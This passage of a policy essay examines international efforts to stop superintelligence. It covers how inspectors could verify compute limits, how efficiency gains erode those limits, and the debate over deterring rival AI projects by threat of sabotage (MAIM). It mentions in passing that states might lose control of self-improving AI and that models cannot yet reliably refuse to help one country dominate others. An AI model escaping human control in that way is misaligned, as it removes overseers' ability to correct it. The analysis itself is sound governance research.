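Which game governments are playing therefore depends on how dangerous they think winning would be. Miotti (2026), who runs ControlAI, says in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also uses game theory to question whether a pause would go against a country's self-interest. It cites polling in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But it also reports that critics of a ban pointed to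 the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced a plan to invest more than $53 billion in pursuing superintelligence.

Another page on the book's website, *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, accepts that a government might gamble if it saw a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. It argues that the real odds are far worse and that leaders who understood them would want a treaty. Even so, it says treaty members may have to use force against a country determined to go ahead.

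That caution seems right. If ten governments could build ASI and each had an independent 90% chance of seeing the danger, the chance that all ten would see it is about 35%. Shared fear would make a coalition larger and its threats more credible, but it would not remove the need for threats. Companies would also resist. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, by one of the MIRI drafters, puts the market for CFCs around the time of the ozone treaty at about $10 billion and Nvidia's stock at $4 trillion. The gap in yearly sales is much smaller, since $4 trillion is Nvidia's value rather than its sales, but it is still large.

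### What inspectors could detect

To verify compliance, inspectors must check both that declared data centres are doing what their owners say and that nobody has hidden others. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to do this.

| Method | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features built into chips | A record of what each chip ran | States may not trust the supplier |
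| Taps on the links between chips | Data traffic that does not match the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Computing that the declared work does not account for | Checking the claims probably requires separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblowers | Hidden sites or false declarations | Staff may be few and loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | People may lie successfully |
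| Intelligence agencies | Any of these violations | Other states cannot easily check the findings |

The last three methods could begin with little preparation. Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably get around the first three until engineers have made substantial progress. In the meantime, inspectors could limit the speed of the cables between chips. Training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does, so slow cables would prevent training while still letting finished models run. The MIRI draft would have owners switch their chips off if inspectors could not trust any method.

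Hidden data centres become much harder to find as they get smaller. Scher and colleagues think one with 100,000 chips would be easy to find, and one with 10,000 probably would be too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect groups of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for uses of thousands of chips over several months, but the MIRI limit is 16 chips. Smuggling has left many chips out of official records, so inspectors would start with an incomplete count.

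Research would be even harder to monitor. The leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough that inspectors could interview many of them and notice if well-known people disappeared into a secret project. But a handful of researchers looking for a new method on ordinary computers could easily go unnoticed.

### How better methods weaken the limits

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose training a dangerous model now takes 100,000 H100s three months. The table shows how many chips could do it in three months in later years.

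| Years from now | If the need falls 3-fold a year | If it falls 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 33,000 | 1,700 |
| 2 | 11,000 | 28 |
| 4 | 1,200 | Under 1 |
| 8 | 15 | Under 1 |

At the slower rate, the project would shrink in about four years from one that satellites could easily spot to one they might miss, and in eight years it would fall below the MIRI limit of 16 chips. At the faster rate, it would fall below that limit soon after two years. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computing needed about sevenfold.

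The MIRI draft bans research into more efficient training, though its drafters would normally oppose such a ban. Members could forbid their citizens to help with this research abroad, but denying chips to a state outside the treaty would not stop its scientists from thinking of better methods. Each improvement would make the chips that state already had more useful.

The draft assumes that people can safely keep running existing models. When its drafters wrote it in 2025, they thought those models could do little to speed up the creation of ASI. That assumption may not hold for long. Barnett warns that AI companies are racing to automate AI research, which could lead directly to catastrophically dangerous models. If running a model can help produce a more dangerous one, inspectors would have to monitor what models do as well as how companies train them. That would be far harder, because a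 model trained on 100,000 chips can run on a few.

### What governments proposed in 2026

Official proposals in 2026 contained much less about enforcement. In September, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would apply to people and companies in the United States and would not penalise other governments for allowing the same work.

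On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) says Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. These topics include no penalty for countries that refuse to join or break their promises. Independent checks could help reveal violations, but other governments would still have to decide how to respond.

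The G20 has threatened sanctions before, when it warned tax havens in 2009, but those havens were not members. The group works by consensus, so either the United States or China, which are both members, could keep penalties out of the compact.

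## Deterring a rival's AI project by threat of sabotage

The United States and China can each veto UN sanctions, and a coalition's embargo might not stop either. But each could try to wreck the other's AI project before it succeeded. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI, proposed a system of deterrence based on this possibility. If any state tried to gain sole control of ASI, its rivals would sabotage the attempt, so no state would expect to succeed. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD).

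### Why rivals might attack an AI project

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the argument while answering its critics:

1. A state that alone had ASI could develop new weapons much faster than its rivals, and might even find a way to disable their nuclear forces.
2. The likeliest route to such a lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human researchers and design their own successors. A lead of a few months could then become overwhelming.
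3. People would supervise this process only loosely, so the state running it might lose control of the result.
4. Rivals would therefore be in danger whether or not the developer kept control, and they could not trust a promise of peaceful use.
5. Rivals are able to interfere. The largest data centres are hard to hide or bury, most laboratories have weak security, and the best chips come from a fragile supply chain.

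The argument is partly a prediction that states would sabotage one another's projects even if nobody had proposed a doctrine, and partly a recommendation that governments make their threats more orderly by agreeing on a ladder of escalation. The ladder would start with spying and covert interference in training runs, then move to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centres. A government would have several chances to back down before the worst attacks.

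Other measures would make an attack less likely to start a war. Developers would build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Governments would not protect their projects so heavily that rivals could only launch a missile strike or do nothing. They would also regularly discuss which activities they would not tolerate. They would let one another verify where chips were and inspect data centres, perhaps with the help of AI. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to give governments a reason to accept these inspections.

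### How the threat differs from nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence works by threatening retaliation after an attack. MAIM threatens to stop a project before it can do any harm.

| | Nuclear deterrence | Threat of AI sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| What sets off the response | A nuclear attack | A project that seems likely to give a rival dominance |
| What the response does | Punishes the attacker | Delays or destroys the project |
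| What the threatening state must preserve | Enough weapons to strike back | Its ability to observe and disrupt the project |
| Whether it must know who attacked | Yes | No, because it responds to a project |

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence reliable. Among them, a nuclear launch is unmistakable, the victim can see who is responsible, and the victim's surviving weapons will almost certainly get through. They find that AI sabotage lacks some of these features and may lack the others. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong test because their threat doesn't depend on retaliation, and a sabotaged project still fails even if nobody can prove who sabotaged it.

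That answers the point about attribution but not the one about visibility. A state needs much better information to sabotage an AI project than to retaliate for a nuclear attack, because it has to judge what an unfinished project will become, while retaliation only requires knowing that the attack happened.

### What the threat needs

For the threat to work, a government must know which activity its rival won't tolerate. The rival must detect that activity in time and have a reliable way to disrupt it. If the project is disrupted, the government must not retaliate or start again in a better-protected place. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that the rival must seem willing to act, and that the expected loss must outweigh the expected gain.

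Suppose a government would gain 100 from being the only one with ASI, and the attempt would cost 20. Its rival has a 70% chance of detecting the project in time, a 60% chance of then deciding to act, and a 70% chance of stopping the project if it acts. The rival therefore has about a 29% chance of stopping the project, and the attempt has an expected value of about 71 − 20 = 51. To make the attempt not worthwhile, the rival would need more than an 80% chance of stopping it, or about 93% at each of the three steps.

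The required chance is so high because sabotage takes away little besides the project. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, pointed out in 2025 that a government loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged. In the example, giving up saves only the 20 that the attempt would have cost. Threatening targets unrelated to AI would give the government more to lose by trying, but MIRI warns that this would turn a threat of denial into a more dangerous threat of punishment.

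Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a government that continued its project. That government would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. If it kept refusing inspections as the sabotage grew worse, its rivals would also learn how determined it was. These effects could slow a race, but that is a more modest aim than deterring a determined government.

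### Whether a rival could see the danger in time

MIRI considers the proposal's main weakness to be that it lacks a clear line that outsiders can monitor. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. According to MIRI, a government would have very little time to respond by then. The forbidden work would also look much like ordinary software development, and might use the same models in the same data centre.

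A developer could also approach the line gradually, as in Schelling's example of the child who wades into the water. AI companies already use their models for part of their research. If those models made a laboratory's research 10% faster each month than the month before, no single month's gain would look like a breach, but after two years the research would be going about ten times as fast.

Drawing the line earlier, at models capable of automating research, creates other problems. A model's abilities are hard to predict before training and can grow afterwards as people find better ways to use it. A foreign government would have to rely on spies to assess them. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that observing a rival's progress is harder than the proposal assumes.

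Inspections would help, but MIRI sees a circular argument here. Governments are supposed to accept inspections because they fear sabotage, yet without inspections their rivals may not know when to carry out the threat.

One of the two replies Hendrycks and Khoja make is that, under most projections, an intelligence recursion would take months or years to produce ASI, which would leave time to respond. If it took six months, and a rival needed two months to notice, one to confirm the evidence and one to decide what to do, the rival would have two months left for sabotage. If it took only three months, the recursion would finish before the rival had decided what to do.

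Second, supporters of deterrence by sabotage argue that a threat can deter without a precise limit. American generals have indicated that the United States might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure. They have never said exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no country has used a cyberattack to shut down the American power grid. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives a similar example: Russia doesn't know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but the uncertainty still restrains it.

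In both examples, however, the victim would notice the event, and only the victim's response is uncertain. With AI, a rival might not know that anything had happened. Ambiguity can discourage a government from testing a limit, but it doesn't help the rival detect a breach.

MIRI would set the limit earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders can observe both more easily, and an attack at that stage would come well before a dangerous model existed, but such a limit would also delay useful AI. It would resemble the limits in MIRI's later draft treaty, except that rivals would enforce it by threatening one another instead of through a common inspection system.

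### Whether states would act and the damage would last

Delaney divides the prediction into three steps and estimates how likely each is if the previous ones hold. For simplicity, he assumes that the United States leads and China threatens sabotage.

| Step | Estimate | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has ASI | 70% | Nuclear weapons might still protect China |
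| China's sabotage delays American AI by at least six months | 60% | China might fear retaliation or expect to catch up |
| The United States backs down to avoid a world war | 60% | American developers might continue in protected or scattered sites |

Multiplying these gives his estimate of about a 25% chance that this dynamic slows AI development by at least six months. Such a delay would fall far short of preventing ASI. The result is sensitive to the estimate for each step. If each step had an 80% chance, the total would be about 51%.

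In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that even artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks) would let a country safely attack a well-prepared nuclear power. Nobody could fully test a plan to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its command systems off computer networks. If Fearon is right, a nuclear power that falls behind in AI can still protect itself from invasion, so it has less reason to start a war over a data centre. Karl Mueller of RAND replies in the same volume that leaders will act on what they believe AI can do, even if they are wrong.

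Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that governments would act in time. Most people see training an AI model as legitimate business and a missile strike on a data centre as an outrage. A government would have to reverse that judgment while still unsure how powerful the model would be. It could also hope to steal the finished model, which might make an attack unnecessary. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that ideas about acceptable force change with circumstances, and that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. They add that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and prepare cyberattacks without needing much justification.

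Governments seem more likely to start sabotaging one another's AI projects than to do lasting damage. MIRI notes that developers monitor training closely and could return to a saved copy if something went wrong. Computer worms may also spread poorly across different kinds of hardware, and operators could switch machines off once they noticed an attack. In role-playing exercises about a race between the United States and China, the MIRI author often saw both sides sabotage each other. This slowed their projects, but even physical attacks never stopped AI development in the games the author had seen.

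Delaney thinks sabotage could do more damage than this suggests, because moving the work to protected places would take time and money. An attacker could also secretly alter a model, or just claim to have altered it, which might make the other government afraid to use it for military planning.

Still, delay changes the outcome of a race only if it sets one side back more than the other. Suppose one country is 12 months from ASI and its rival is 18 months away. If the rival delays the leader by six months, they draw level, but if the leader also delays the rival by six months, they finish at months 18 and 24, in the same order as before. Both governments have more time to negotiate or make their systems safer, but neither is more secure against the other unless it uses that time well.

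### Whether sabotage could lead to nuclear war

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr repeats the main objections to MAIM from an early critique he wrote with two RAND researchers. The three argued that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. They also warned that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each country would watch the other's laboratories with growing suspicion and one might attack because it had misread the evidence.

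Mazarr argues that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) reverses what kept the Cold War stable. Each superpower could absorb a first strike and still destroy the other, so neither gained by attacking early. Under MAIM, the purpose is to attack early, and a government that waits too long may lose its chance. A superintelligent AI might even help its owner block the attack.

The target could also threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States said it might use nuclear weapons in response to a very damaging cyberattack. China might then prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. The United States could strengthen this deterrent by promising massive retaliation and protecting its data centres, although Wildeford and Delaney admit that this would also be dangerous.

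Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from racing to build ASI, whether or not governments adopt MAIM. Poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would frighten rivals anyway, and agreed steps of escalation would give them options short of war. They also reject the RAND researchers' description of the threat as "unilateral and coercive". They see sabotage as self-defence against an aggressor trying to dominate every other country, though this argument faces the same legal difficulties as the draft treaties.

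Their reply is convincing if governments already expect ASI to determine which of them survives. Otherwise, a doctrine of preparing attacks could help create the fear it is meant to manage. The gradual approach also has the drawback that a small cyberattack shows the target where it is vulnerable, as the discovery of Stuxnet did for Iran, so each warning may make the next attack less effective. A government that doubted it would get a second chance might skip the early steps.

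Even a small risk of war in each crisis would add up. If mutual sabotage caused two crises a year, each with an independent 1% chance of leading to war, the chance of war within ten years would be about 18%. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) rate the risk of war as high in a world that relies on threats of sabotage, the risk of losing control of AI as medium, and the risk of misuse as low. Laboratories would need enough security to keep terrorists out, but not so much that rival governments couldn't observe and disrupt their work. Barnett and Scher would rather use such a period to move to an agreement with inspections.

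### Restraint by the leading state

The leading state could also try to make its rivals less afraid. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other governments that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it the power to do so. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that rivals could never trust such a promise. Patell and Guest think the promise might reduce the risk of a preventive attack even if rivals did not fully believe it.

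A rival may be unsure whether AI can make one country dominant, whether the United States will reach that position first, and whether it would abuse it. Suppose the rival puts these chances at 50%, 60% and 50%, which gives a combined chance of 15%. If the rival would lose 1,000 from domination, its expected loss is 150, so a preventive attack that was certain to work would be worthwhile even if it meant a loss of 120. If American restraint lowered the chance of abuse from 50% to 30%, the expected loss would fall to 90 and the attack would no longer be worthwhile.

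Patell and Guest identify two obstacles to a believable promise by the United States. AI might make the country so powerful that today's penalties would no longer restrain it. Its intentions could also change, because new leaders took office or because the current ones were tempted by their new power.

Spending money to show goodwill would not help much. Suppose a peaceful government would gain 50 by avoiding an attack, while one that secretly planned to dominate its rivals would gain 200. The second government would pay any amount that the first would, so rivals couldn't tell from the spending which kind they faced. A better signal would be a promise not to attack other countries' sovereignty, backed by something the government would lose only if it broke the promise, such as assets in escrow. To restrain the aggressive government, the assets would have to be worth more to it than domination,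 which may be impossible.

Patell and Guest therefore suggest combining several weaker measures. American officials could hold regular talks with rivals, which would also show whether their reassurances were working. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how their models should behave. More ambitiously, they could build models that were unable to help dominate other countries or that refused to, but nobody can yet make a model refuse such requests reliably. Other governments would also struggle to verify that the United States was not secretly keeping a model without these limits.

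Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Both countries would also watch each other's progress, keep investing so that neither fell far behind, and protect their societies against attacks and accidents involving AI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and preparing to counter new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is not meant to win the AI race or slow it down.

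This approach conflicts with MAIM over how well to protect data centres. Under MAIM, a heavily protected project looks like preparation for a bid for dominance, whereas Mazarr and his RAND colleagues think protection makes a surprise attack less tempting. Which view is right depends partly on how quickly AI advances. Mazarr expects progress to come unevenly and in many small steps, so that neither country suddenly becomes helpless. If AI recursively improving itself produced ASI within months, a country that had given up sabotage might have few ways left to stop it.

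Restraint also addresses only the fear that a rival will misuse ASI. A promise to respect China's sovereignty would not protect China if American developers lost control of their system. To reduce that danger, the United States would have to show that it was developing ASI safely, or stop developing it.

### How governments see the threat

In early 2026 Mazarr saw little sign that either the American or the Chinese government was thinking as MAIM predicts. American officials and AI executives believed they were ahead and could stay there. Most reports suggested that Chinese experts expected a gradual competition, in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model. Delaney adds that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that language models will lead to ASI. This makes a Chinese attack less likely for now, but it also means China might notice the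 danger late and respond in a panic.

Chinese officials may also see little difference between American companies and the American government. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated Google DeepMind's achievements as part of American state power. A company's promise to win the race could therefore alarm Beijing even if nobody in Washington had approved it. Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, advises the leading country not to exaggerate AGI's military potential, but notes that companies have strong reasons to do so when seeking investors.

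In September 2026 Jacob Stokes of CNAS, who had worked on national security in the Obama administration, published a report on how the United States should respond if China approached AGI. Wilkins (2026) writes in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* that the report urged the United States to consider striking Chinese data centres and to begin preparing drills. The German technology site WinFuture called this a "crazy proposal" in the title of its article, *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026). The report is not American policy, but it would give Chinese planners a reason to protect or hide their data centres and make an American promise of restraint harder to believe.
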